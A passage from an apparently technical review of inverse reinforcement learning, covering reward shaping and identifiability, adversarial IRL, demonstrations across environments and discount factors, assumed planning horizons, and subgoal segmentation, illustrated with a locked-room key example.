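$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the person does. Individual steps can still add reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, but a machine can't gain any overall by repeating a loop. Picking up the key adds 0.9, and putting it down one step later subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the two cancel.

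*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can finish. If being outside had a potential of −2, for example, going out would earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so a machine would do better to stay in the room forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping is the only adjustment guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant. In a particular environment, other changes may also preserve it, which is how Reward B fits the locked room without being a shaped version of Reward A.

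The paper was meant to help machines learn faster. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to find by trial and error, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, and the paper gives methods for building potentials from subgoals. Crediting a machine for reaching a subgoal doesn't change which behaviour is best, provided the machine loses the credit when it moves on. This is a problem for IRL, because a learner that sees only behaviour can't tell whether it has recovered the person's reward or a shaped version of it.

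Recent work has extended this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to both econometrics and machine learning, and states that rewards for state-action pairs are determined only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the result for very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones. It adds that the learner may also change the reward freely in cases the demonstrator's policy never reaches.

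### When a learned reward survives a change

When the door is open, the full Reward C gives the right behaviour, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem guarantees for any environment. Going out without the key earns 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, while fetching the key first earns 0.9 and then nothing for going out, so the machine goes straight out.

But nobody leaves a locked room without the key, so the recordings contain no evidence about what leaving without it should earn, and the learner has to fill in that score. If it generalises from the recordings and gives no reward for leaving in any circumstances, it will fetch the key, because that earns 0.9 and leaving without it earns 0. The full formula still works after the change, but the part that the learner could have inferred from the recordings doesn't.

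Fu and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the learner attaches its scores to actions. Suppose it gives 0.9 for reaching towards the table, because in the recordings this resulted in holding the key. If somebody then moves the key, reaching towards the table still earns 0.9, and the machine can keep reaching because it always ends up without the key. At a discount factor of 0.9, reaching forever is worth 9, much more than going outside.

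Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. A reward for having the key then pays at every step for as long as the person has it, so anyone who wanted the key for its own sake would have a reason to stay. The person in the recording left at once. If going out is worth 1 and each step with the key is worth $k$, leaving immediately is best only if

$$1 \ge k + 0.9 \times 1$$

which means that $k$ is at most 0.1. When the door is open, going straight out is worth 1 and fetching the key first is worth $k + 0.9$, so the same inequality decides what the machine should do. By leaving as soon as they had the key, the person has already shown that a moment with it isn't worth a moment's delay. Reward B fails this test by a wide margin.

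Fu and colleagues prove a general version for noisily rational demonstrators. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the learner finds a state-only reward that explains the behaviour, that reward gives the right policy however the environment changes. They also prove that a reward must be state-only to give the right policy under every possible change. The first result needs a condition on the training environment, which holds, for example, when the agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in each of them. This example doesn't always fit people, who can usually stay where they are but can't always return to an earlier state.

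**Adversarial IRL**, their algorithm, puts this into practice with two networks. One is a policy, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The discriminator scores each step with

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

and the policy trains on a reward computed from the discriminator's output, which improves as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. The two take turns. Because $h$ has the form of a shaping potential, it can absorb the shaping and leave $g$ as the reward. In environments where actions have certain outcomes and the true reward is state-only, Fu and colleagues show that at the optimum $g$ equals that reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant. The algorithm then separates what the demonstrator wants from what is merely useful for getting it. Without the restriction,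 the best score for each action is just the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it, which is imitation again.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2017) tested adversarial IRL with demonstrators trained on a known reward that was hidden from the learner. When the environment was then changed, policies trained on the recovered state-only rewards were optimal or close to it, while methods that ignored reward shaping failed. When the environment stayed the same, adversarial IRL did about as well as an imitation method that recovers no reward. The advantage therefore appeared where the theory predicts it, but the demonstrators were simulated agents that satisfied the model's assumptions about how they choose actions.

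Human goals don't fit the state-only assumption as neatly. A person may be willing to borrow a key but not to steal it, although either way they end up holding it. A designer can include how the person got the key in the state, but has to think of doing so beforehand. Restricting rewards to states can also make the inference sensitive to small errors. Metelli and colleagues construct an example in which the demonstrator's action leads to one of two outcomes with nearly even odds. An arbitrarily small error in those odds changes which outcome seems more likely, and shifts the set of compatible state-only rewards by at least 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the restriction, such errors have only small effects.

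### Asking the same question in different rooms

Demonstrations from several environments might identify the reward when those from one environment can't. In a second recording, the door is already open, and the person walks out without the key. Reward B is incompatible with this recording if the person noticed the key.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how much of a person's reward function a learner can infer from behaviour across many tasks. The person brings the same private reward to every task, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, and each task adds a reward that the learner knows, such as one for parking the car. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. Amin et al. prove that two private rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same optimal behaviour in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant, so a learner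 should have to leave at most a constant undetermined.

Even adding a constant to the reward is harmless only because their tasks never end. In the locked room, an extra 0.2 per step would make staying inside worth 2 and leaving with the key in hand worth only 1.2, so the agent would do better to stay.

When the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the person's private reward for each state by adjusting a known bonus or penalty for staying there. In each task, the person chooses between staying and moving to a neutral state worth zero. If they stay, their private reward plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero. The next task sets the bonus or penalty so that the person's choice halves the range of possible rewards. For rewards between −1 and 1, ten tasks bring every estimate to within 0.001. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration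 includes a choice for every state.

Ordinary human data fall far short of these conditions. The learner has to be able to design any task and place the person in any state. The person has to respond optimally and value the artificial bonus exactly as much as the learner assumes. Some choice experiments somewhat resemble this setup, unlike recordings of everyday behavior.

A more realistic version lets the world choose the tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal is worse than theirs by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps a region of candidate rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and cuts away part of the region after each mistake. With $d$ the number of states minus one, Amin and colleagues show that it makes at most

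$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For four states and a tolerance of 0.1 this comes to about 100, and for a hundred states to nearly 120,000. They also prove that the worst case must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. In a kinder world the learner might need far fewer corrections, but it may never find the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, it can simply repeat what the person showed it.

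This arrangement resembles an assistant that people correct as they use it, so real data could meet some of its conditions. But it relies on people noticing when the assistant has done badly. Amin and colleagues suggest that a failure nobody notices shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for parking a car, but less so for career advice, because someone may take ten years to find out that the advice was bad.

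### Patient and impatient demonstrators

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses existing demonstrations from people who share a reward but act in different environments or have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues had shown that two such demonstrators can be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues turned this result into a condition that a computer can check.

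Each demonstrator's policy leaves one free number per state, so with $|S|$ states, two demonstrators leave $2|S|$ unknowns. But both sets of numbers have to produce the same reward for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations. If $I$ is the identity matrix and $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

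$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

The rank is the number of unknowns that the equations determine, and it is one short of the total because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares from two demonstrators whose movements went astray to different degrees.

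Demonstrations from people with different discount factors can also resolve the ambiguity in the reward within a single environment, provided that the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. Shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to construct it, which was 0.9 for Reward C. An impatient person in the locked room might have the key in hand and a discount factor of 0.5. If they want only to be outside, as in Reward A, waiting a step reduces their discounted reward by 0.5, compared with 0.1 under Reward C. They would linger much more often under Reward C, so a learner that knows both discount factors could tell the two rewards apart. Learning the discount factors together with the reward is harder.

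Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what people do, demonstrators' behaviour can't fully determine the reward, however many there are. Someone may love sunshine, but if they can't bring it about, an extra reward for sunny days changes none of their choices. Not knowing about this preference doesn't matter if the machine can't affect the weather either, but it would matter if the machine had powers that the demonstrators lacked.

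This suggests settling for a reward that works in the environments where the machine will operate. Rolland and colleagues show that two demonstrators are enough for this exactly when a demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the first two provide. In a grid with wind, where the reward cannot be identified, demonstrators under four wind patterns were enough to produce optimal behaviour under others. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments with small random shocks were enough to predict behaviour in a third with much larger ones.

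*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes the same approach to games in which one player responds to another. It looks for a reward that would lead to nearly the same responses, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the learner sees responses to only one fixed strategy, whichever strategy that is.

Assumptions about the form of the reward also narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, all of which it knew. The learner could then recover the weights exactly, whereas without this restriction no number of demonstrators would have been enough. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes assuming that the true reward is zero almost everywhere or has some other simple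 structure. In the locked room, this would favour Reward A over Reward C, which penalises waiting and putting down the key. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding demonstrators who are worse at the task alongside an optimal one can also shrink the set considerably. They help to the extent that the learner knows how much worse they are.

Ordinary human data meet only some of the conditions for exact recovery. People's circumstances vary, and Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person adapting to a changing environment could replace several demonstrators. This also avoids assuming that different people want the same thing. The learner can estimate how the environment works from samples if the rank condition holds by a large enough margin. But the theorem also requires the probability of every action in every state, a known amount of noise, and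 demonstrators who follow the noisy-rational rule or a closely related one. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model.

Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much this matters depends on what the reward is for. The reward has to match what people really want if the aim is to find out what they want, but not if a machine uses it only to imitate them better. Skalse doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A locked room may be narrow enough, since a few recordings with the door open would settle whether the person wanted the key. But to find out whether they were leaving to catch a bus or to get some air, the learner would need recordings from days when the buses weren't running and the person knew it.

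## How far ahead the learner assumes the demonstrator plans

To infer a reward from a recording, a learner has to assume how far ahead the person was planning, and that assumption determines whether it infers a near goal or a distant one. For example, the recording might show a person walking to a key that unlocks an exit. A learner that assumes the person looks only one step ahead must conclude that they like something about the key or about being closer to it, but if it assumes they look ten steps ahead, they may only want to get out.

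MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), let the designer choose this horizon. Their demonstrator model is a **receding-horizon controller**, which plans the best actions for the next $h$ steps, takes the first one, and then plans another $h$ steps from the resulting state. With $h = 0$, it can't look ahead, so the learned reward can only rank the actions in each state, which is imitation expressed as a reward. With $h = 1$, the reward has to make each next state attractive or unattractive by itself, and one reward that does this has the form of the long-run value function. With a large enough $h$, the best-fitting reward may be the one the person was pursuing.

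### Old values in a new room

Suppose the key is three steps to the person's left and the exit is three steps to their right. The person wants only to be outside, which is worth 1, and their discount factor is 0.9. While the door is locked, getting out takes nine steps, three to the key and six back to the exit.

A learner that assumes a one-step horizon can't explain this walk with the true reward, because the first eight steps earn nothing. It can explain the walk if the reward it infers for each step includes the value of everything the step leads to. That gives a reward of about 0.43 for a step left, 0.39 for standing still and 0.35 for a step right. These are the action values of a far-sighted person, which the learner has mistaken for the person's rewards.

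When the door is open, a person who wants to be outside turns right, because they can leave in three steps, which is worth 0.81. A machine that looks one step ahead and uses the old scores turns left and fetches the key.

Longer horizons correct this. Take the true reward $r$ and shape it, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem allows, using the person's value function $V$ in the locked room as the potential. Over a window of $h$ steps, the shaped rewards sum to

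$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^h V(s_{t+h}) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

The last term is the same whatever the machine does next, so its choice depends on the true reward it can collect in $h$ steps plus $\gamma^h$ times the value its final state had in the locked room. This shaped reward fits the demonstrations at every horizon, but the weight on the locked-room values is 0.9 at one step, 0.53 at six steps and under 0.01 at 45. In the example, a machine that looks one or two steps ahead still goes for the key. At three steps, the exit is within its planning horizon and it walks straight out, provided the learner has guessed correctly that leaving without the key is worth as much as leaving with it.

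### How the algorithm works

In MacGlashan and Littman's algorithm, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the kind of square the agent is standing on. The learner knows the features and knows how actions change the state, and it has to find the weights. For each state in the demonstrations, it computes the value of every action over the chosen horizon:

$$Q^h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{h-1}(s')\big], \qquad V^0(s) = 0$$

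Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. To find $V^{h-1}$, the algorithm repeats the calculation from each possible next state with one step fewer, and so on down to zero. Working back up, it averages the action values in each state using the noisy-rational probabilities to get the state's value. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best action instead, but the next stage needs slopes, and the maximum has no well-defined slope where a small change in the weights switches the best action.

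The recursion also computes how much each value would change if a given weight increased slightly. The learner uses these slopes to adjust the weights so that the recorded actions become more probable, then repeats the process. MacGlashan and Littman ran 10 or 15 rounds of this. When $h = 0$, the recursion has nothing to evaluate, so the learner scores each action directly with its own set of weights.

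The amount of computation depends on the horizon. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, but on a grid most of them pass through the same squares, so the algorithm can store its results and reuse them. For 900 squares and horizons up to 45, it stores at most 40,500 values. If an action can have very many outcomes, the algorithm can sample a few of them.

### Three small experiments

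The first test used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The demonstrator's reward was 1 for a blue goal square, −10 for red, green and purple squares, and 0 for yellow or empty ones. After four optimal demonstrations, the learner had to reach the goal from two new starting points, and then from a familiar starting point with the goal in a new place. MacGlashan and Littman compared learners that assumed different planning horizons with a decision tree trained to copy the demonstrator's actions. The table gives the number of obstacles each learner hit.

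| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Goal moved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| Horizon 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Every learner that looked at least one step ahead reached the goal each time. But there were only three tests, all on one map, and the whole improvement from horizon 1 to horizon 6 was a difference of three obstacles.

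The learners also had different features. At horizon 45, the reward could depend only on the kind of square the agent was on. At shorter horizons, it could also depend on the agent's distance from the nearest square of each kind. Some such addition was necessary because an agent that sees only six steps ahead can't otherwise tell which way to go when the goal is twenty squares away. However, distances also make it easy to express a reward that looks like a value function. The reward learned at horizon 6 rose smoothly towards the goal, resembling the demonstrator's value function more than the demonstrator's reward, which changes abruptly from one square to the next. The learner at horizon 45 couldn't express such a slope because it had no distance features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

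The distances probably also explain the gap between horizons 0 and 1. An agent that knows only that the goal is twelve squares away can't tell which way to go, but if it looks one step ahead, it can see which move reduces the distance to eleven. Because the distance updates when the goal moves, a machine can cope with the change after learning little more than "closer to blue is better", which is an instrumental preference. The decision tree used the agent's position on the map, and did worse when MacGlashan and Littman gave it the relative features.

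The second test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to climb out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build speed. One of the authors drove a single demonstration. In the "good" version, the car backed down the front slope and up the far side before driving out. The learner with horizon 0 did best after this demonstration, getting out in 107 steps, compared with 134 at horizon 1 and 139 at horizon 4. MacGlashan and Littman suspect that the driver had backed up too far and that the learners that looked ahead copied the mistake.

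In the "bad" version, the car started at the top of the back slope and accelerated out without rocking. Both methods of copying actions failed when they started from the bottom of the valley, while horizon 1 got out in 147 steps and horizon 4 in 141. The learned reward shows why horizon 1 worked. The demonstrated car was slowest on the back slope, so the learner inferred that a slow car should be there. Its own car backed up, ran forward, lost speed, and went back again, which put it roughly where the demonstration had begun. The learner had mistaken an accident of the starting position for a goal, and this goal happened to help.

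The third test was a lunar lander game with two demonstrations. A logistic regression that copied the demonstrations landed in 34 steps from an easy start, largely by repeating one of them, but failed from a harder start. When the learner assumed a horizon of 1, it landed from the harder start in 242 steps. It took 115 steps with a horizon of 3 and 72 with a horizon of 5. Raising the horizon from 3 to 5 increased the training time from about 4 seconds to nearly 30.

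Neither of these tests includes a long horizon, because exact planning with no limit on the horizon is intractable in continuous states. The only evidence on long horizons is therefore one row of the navigation table. That row gives obstacle counts, which don't show whether the learned weights match the true ones.

### Longer tasks and learned features

The 2015 algorithm requires hand-designed features and knowledge of how actions change the state. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) removes the need for hand-designed features by using a small neural network to represent the goal as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Instead of knowing how actions change the state, the learner needs only a simulator that it can start from any state it reaches.

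At each moment the learner has a plan for the next $K$ actions. It generates many random variations of the plan, runs each in the simulator, and gives more weight to the ones with lower cost. It then lowers the cost of the states the demonstrator passed through in the corresponding $K$ steps, and raises the cost of the states visited by the plans it weighted most heavily. It takes the first action of the weighted average of these plans and repeats from the new state. The recordings need to contain only states, so the method can be used when nobody logged the demonstrator's controls.

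Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that errors in this method grow in proportion to the length of the task. If the learner's plans differ from the demonstrator's by a KL divergence of less than $\varepsilon$ at every step, then over $T$ steps the probabilities of the states they visit differ by less than $T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. They contrast this with the quadratic growth of errors in plain cloning, but the square root makes the advantage smaller than this suggests. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below two millionths.

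The experiments are more persuasive. On six simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as the best competing IRL algorithm when the controls were exact, and usually better when they were noisy. On a 1,000-step task with a one-legged hopping robot, the method learned quickly with a horizon of 5 steps but levelled off at a score of about 1,100. With a horizon of 20, it passed 3,000 within a million simulator steps. With a horizon of 100, it finished only about ten points higher than with 20 and took over ten times as long to get there. The demonstrator scored about 3,220, so looking ahead by 2% of the task's length was enough to come close.

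Another test by Xu, Gao and Hsu gives more direct evidence of what the cost contains. They learned a cost from demonstrations with exact controls, then added noise to the controls and trained a new policy on the old cost. At the highest noise level, the hopper scored about 2,160. A demonstrator acting under the same noise scored about 2,890, and the method scored about 2,770 when it learned from that demonstrator, so the old cost did worse than one learned under noise. Their explanation is that a cost learned in a perfect system can't account for the long-term consequences of actions in a noisy one. We would expect this if the cost partly stores values from the noise-free system. They also warn that planning over short stretches may tie the learned cost to the particular planner that produced it.

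### Why too short a horizon can fit better

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when demonstrations are limited, a learner often matches the expert better by using a discount factor smaller than the expert's real one. They explain this by two errors, one that shrinks as the discount factor is lowered and one that grows.

Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's discount factor and $\hat\gamma$ the one the learner uses, both to infer the reward and to plan with it. Suppose the learner has $N$ pairs of states and actions from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. The loss is the most that the learned policy gives up from any starting state, by the standard of the expert's true reward and discount factor. The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

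$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal at the learner's discount factor under at least one permitted reward.

The first term is the error from inferring the reward from limited data. It falls with more data, but it rises with $\hat\gamma$ because a far-sighted learner has more policies to choose among and can more easily fit chance features of a few recordings. The second term is the error from planning too short-sightedly. It falls as $\hat\gamma$ rises and disappears when $\hat\gamma$ equals $\gamma_0$. The best choice of $\hat\gamma$ may therefore be lower than $\gamma_0$.

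Putting in numbers shows how loose the bound is. With a maximum reward of 1 and a true discount factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. If the learner uses 0.9, the second term is

$$\frac{0.99-0.9}{0.01 \times 0.1} = 90$$

before the first term adds anything. For the second term to fall below 50, the learner's discount factor has to exceed 0.98. At 0.98, on a grid of 100 squares and with 95% confidence, the first term doesn't fall below 50 until the learner has about 38,000 state-action pairs, even if only one policy were possible. With fewer pairs, the bound at that discount factor is no better than the 100 that everyone knew already. It can explain why error might first fall and then rise as the discount factor grows, but it can't predict how large the error will be or where it will be smallest.

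Xu and colleagues consider only rewards under which each state has exactly one action with the highest immediate reward. They conclude that only one policy can be optimal at a discount factor of zero, and that the number grows as the discount factor increases. For any single reward, only one policy is optimal at zero, because a person who cares only about the next reward takes that action in every state. But different permitted rewards can favour different actions, and every policy is optimal for at least one of them. With 100 states and nine actions, $9^{100}$ policies can therefore be optimal at a discount factor of zero.

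The count falls to one only if all the permitted rewards agree on the best immediate action in every state, and a learner that could assume this would already know a great deal. The true reward of someone who wants only to be outside doesn't meet this condition, because most actions give them no immediate reward. Xu and colleagues reply that one can always construct a reward that meets the condition and has the same optimal policy. The obvious way is to give the optimal action the highest immediate reward in each state, but then a learner that knows the best immediate action in each state already knows the expert's whole policy.

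Another problem is that the printed proof doesn't establish the first term. The error in the reward shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$ in the main text, but the bound derived for the same error in the appendix grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Xu and colleagues comment that large errors nonetheless become less likely with more data, but at a fixed level of confidence their appendix bound still grows.

A simpler result in the same paper avoids both difficulties. If the largest error in the learned reward is $e$, the resulting loss is at most $2e/(1-\hat\gamma)$. For an error of 0.01, this limit is 2 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.2 at 0.9. A wrong reward for one square affects a far-sighted machine's choices all over the grid, but it mostly affects a short-sighted machine's choices near that square. This is a plausible reason for short horizons to help when data are scarce, and it doesn't require counting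 policies.

### What the four grid tasks measured

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of task, each with nine actions and a 10% chance of moving at random. Two were grids with a reward of 1 at each goal. The easier grid had four goals on 100 squares, and the harder one had six on 225. The other two tasks had ten coloured objects scattered over 100 squares. In one, objects with one outer colour gave a reward of 3 and those with the other gave 1. In the other, the reward depended in a more complicated way on how close the agent was to objects of each colour.

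They adapted two standard IRL methods to accept different horizons: Ng and Russell's method, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and maximum-entropy IRL, with a true horizon of 20 steps. For each amount of data, they counted the squares on which the learned policy took a different action from the expert.

With limited data, errors generally fell as the horizon grew, reached a minimum below the true horizon, and then rose sharply. With plenty of data, Ng and Russell's method made few errors even at very small discount factors, because it could match the expert's actions nearly square by square and gained little from looking ahead.

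The best discount factor started high, fell steeply as the first data came in, and then climbed slowly. The bound predicts the later climb but not the high start, because its first term is largest when there is very little data and should then favour a small discount factor. Xu and colleagues explain that with hardly any demonstrations, the learner has to guess what to do on squares it has never seen, and looking ahead lets it extend what it knows to neighbouring squares. This is plausible, but the bound does not include this benefit of long horizons.

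Some details of the set-up may have favoured short horizons. In the adapted version of Ng and Russell's method, the learner infers rewards as if the future stopped whenever the expert reached a square missing from the data. It then computes a policy without that cut-off, and the mismatch matters more the further ahead the learner looks. In the maximum-entropy tests, Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrated states fixed and gave each horizon demonstrations of matching length. With 100 states, a learner therefore received either five runs of 20 steps or 20 runs of five steps, each from a new random starting point. The short-horizon learners' demonstrations covered more regions of the grid, which could have helped them whatever horizon they assumed.

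Nobody knows the best horizon in advance, so Xu and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. They set aside 20% of the demonstrations, drew 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99, and used each one to infer a reward from the remaining data. They then kept the discount factor whose policy disagreed with the expert least often on the data they had set aside. This did nearly as well as an oracle that trained on all the data and checked its choice on every square, and clearly better than using the true discount factor. The procedure is sensible and takes little effort for a designer who wants to predict an expert in a familiar setting.

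All of these results measure agreement with the expert's actions on the same grid, with actions that work as they did before, so a learner can score perfectly with the wrong objective. In the task where some objects are worth 3 and others 1, an expert with a discount factor of 0.99 will pass up a nearby object worth 1 for one worth 3 that is up to 109 steps further away, which covers the whole grid. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the true rewards, the learner would do so only if the better object were at most one step further. To match an expert who goes five steps further, the learner has to misstate what the expert wants, either by valuing the better object at more than 32 times the other or by rewarding squares along the way.

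The plain grids don't require planning far ahead. Their goals are all worth the same, so near-sighted and far-sighted planners both head for the nearest one. A short horizon does almost no harm there, so those grids are a weak test of whether a learner has found a distant objective. A stronger test would add walls or change what the actions do, then check whether the learned reward still produced the right behaviour.

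### Learning the horizon and the reward together

Cross-validation picks the horizon that gives the best predictions, which may not be the one the person used. With several demonstrators, it may be possible to infer the real one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Its example is doctors taking patients off ventilators, where a more aggressive schedule suggests that the doctor gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

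A simple search for the reward and discount factors that best separate the experts' actions from the alternatives sometimes gives two experts the same discount factor even though they behave differently. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues first find the states in which the experts' policies are distinguishable, then maximise the smallest advantage of each expert's action in those states. For any given set of discount factors, this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve directly. Trying every combination of discount factors would take time exponential in the number of experts, so an outer search uses the results so far to pick promising combinations.

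For noisily rational experts, they prove that a wrong set of discount factors leaves either no reward that fits or exactly one, up to a constant, which may be false. The second case is a problem because a unique answer looks correct. In their experiments with more than two experts, however, only a small set of discount factors left any reward that fitted. This makes sense because two experts can be enough to determine the reward under whatever discount factors the learner assumes, and a third expert's behaviour can then contradict the assumption. This reasoning depends on the experts sharing the same reward.

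One person's foresight can also vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits a model that allows for this to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking in a driving game. The model contains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for the drivers. Each policy has its own estimate of what comes after those steps. A separate network weights the policies according to the current state.

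Kim and colleagues left out the shaping term that adversarial IRL normally includes. Over a window of $h$ steps, that term would have added a learned value for the final state to the reward that all the policies share. They wanted that value in the separate estimates so that the reward would mean the same thing at every depth.

On held-out episodes, the model's most probable action matched the pedestrian's 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. A mixture of policies is more flexible than a single one, so the gain alone doesn't prove that people's foresight varies as the model infers. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Barnes and colleagues on large-scale route prediction, in which a ten-step horizon predicted people's routes at least as well as an infinite one. In Kim and colleagues' own tasks, the shared reward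 was consistent with the one that standard adversarial IRL had learned. The better predictions therefore seem to have come mainly from a better model of how people plan rather than a different estimate of what they want.

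## Learning subgoals

A learner that assumes a short planning horizon cuts a task off after a fixed number of steps. But people's tasks tend to break at particular points, such as when the person gets the key, and a subgoal learner tries to find these points. It has to infer each stage's boundaries and goal together, because a stage is a run of actions that one goal explains.

### Dividing a demonstration into stages

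*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) extends an earlier method by Michini and How. Each subgoal in the 2018 model is a single state, with a reward for being in that state and none elsewhere. The model is nonparametric, meaning the number of subgoals does not have to be fixed in advance.

The model has two versions. One assigns a subgoal to each state, so a person who returns to a state must have the same subgoal as before. The other assigns a subgoal to each moment, so the person can return to a state with a different subgoal.

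In the room from the last section, the key is three steps to the left and the exit three steps to the right. If the camera records only the person's position, they cross the same squares leftwards and then rightwards, so the learner needs the version that ties subgoals to moments. If the state also included whether they held the key, the single goal of being outside would explain the whole walk, since fetching the key is part of the quickest way out. As Šošić and colleagues point out, a person can seem to change goals merely because the state leaves out something they were responding to.

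To form stages, the model links each moment $i$ to another moment $j$ or to itself:

$$P(c_i = j) \propto \begin{cases} \nu & \text{if } j = i \\ f(\Delta_{ij}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the time between the two moments, $f$ decreases as that time grows, and $\nu$ sets how often a moment links to itself. Moments connected by a chain of links belong to the same stage. The version tied to states works the same way but measures distance by the expected number of steps from one state to the other.

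The next ingredient is the probability of an action given a subgoal. Michini and How used the noisy-rational rule with ordinary action values, which favours subgoals close to the recorded path because discounting shrinks the value of distant ones. That is a poor reason to prefer them, since the recording may have stopped before the person arrived. Šošić and colleagues therefore rescale the values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

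$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \bar Q(s,a \mid g)\big), \qquad \bar Q = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

A given $\beta$ now means the same thing in every task. At $\beta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, the person is nine times as likely to take the best action as the worst.

The score for a possible stage $C$ averages over the subgoals that might explain it:

$$L(C) = \sum_g P(g) \prod_{d \in C} P(a_d \mid s_d, g)$$

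The learner starts with some arrangement of links and revises it by Gibbs sampling, which removes one link at a time and draws a replacement at random. If a new link would join stages $A$ and $B$, the sampler multiplies that link's weight by $L(A \cup B) / \big(L(A)\,L(B)\big)$.

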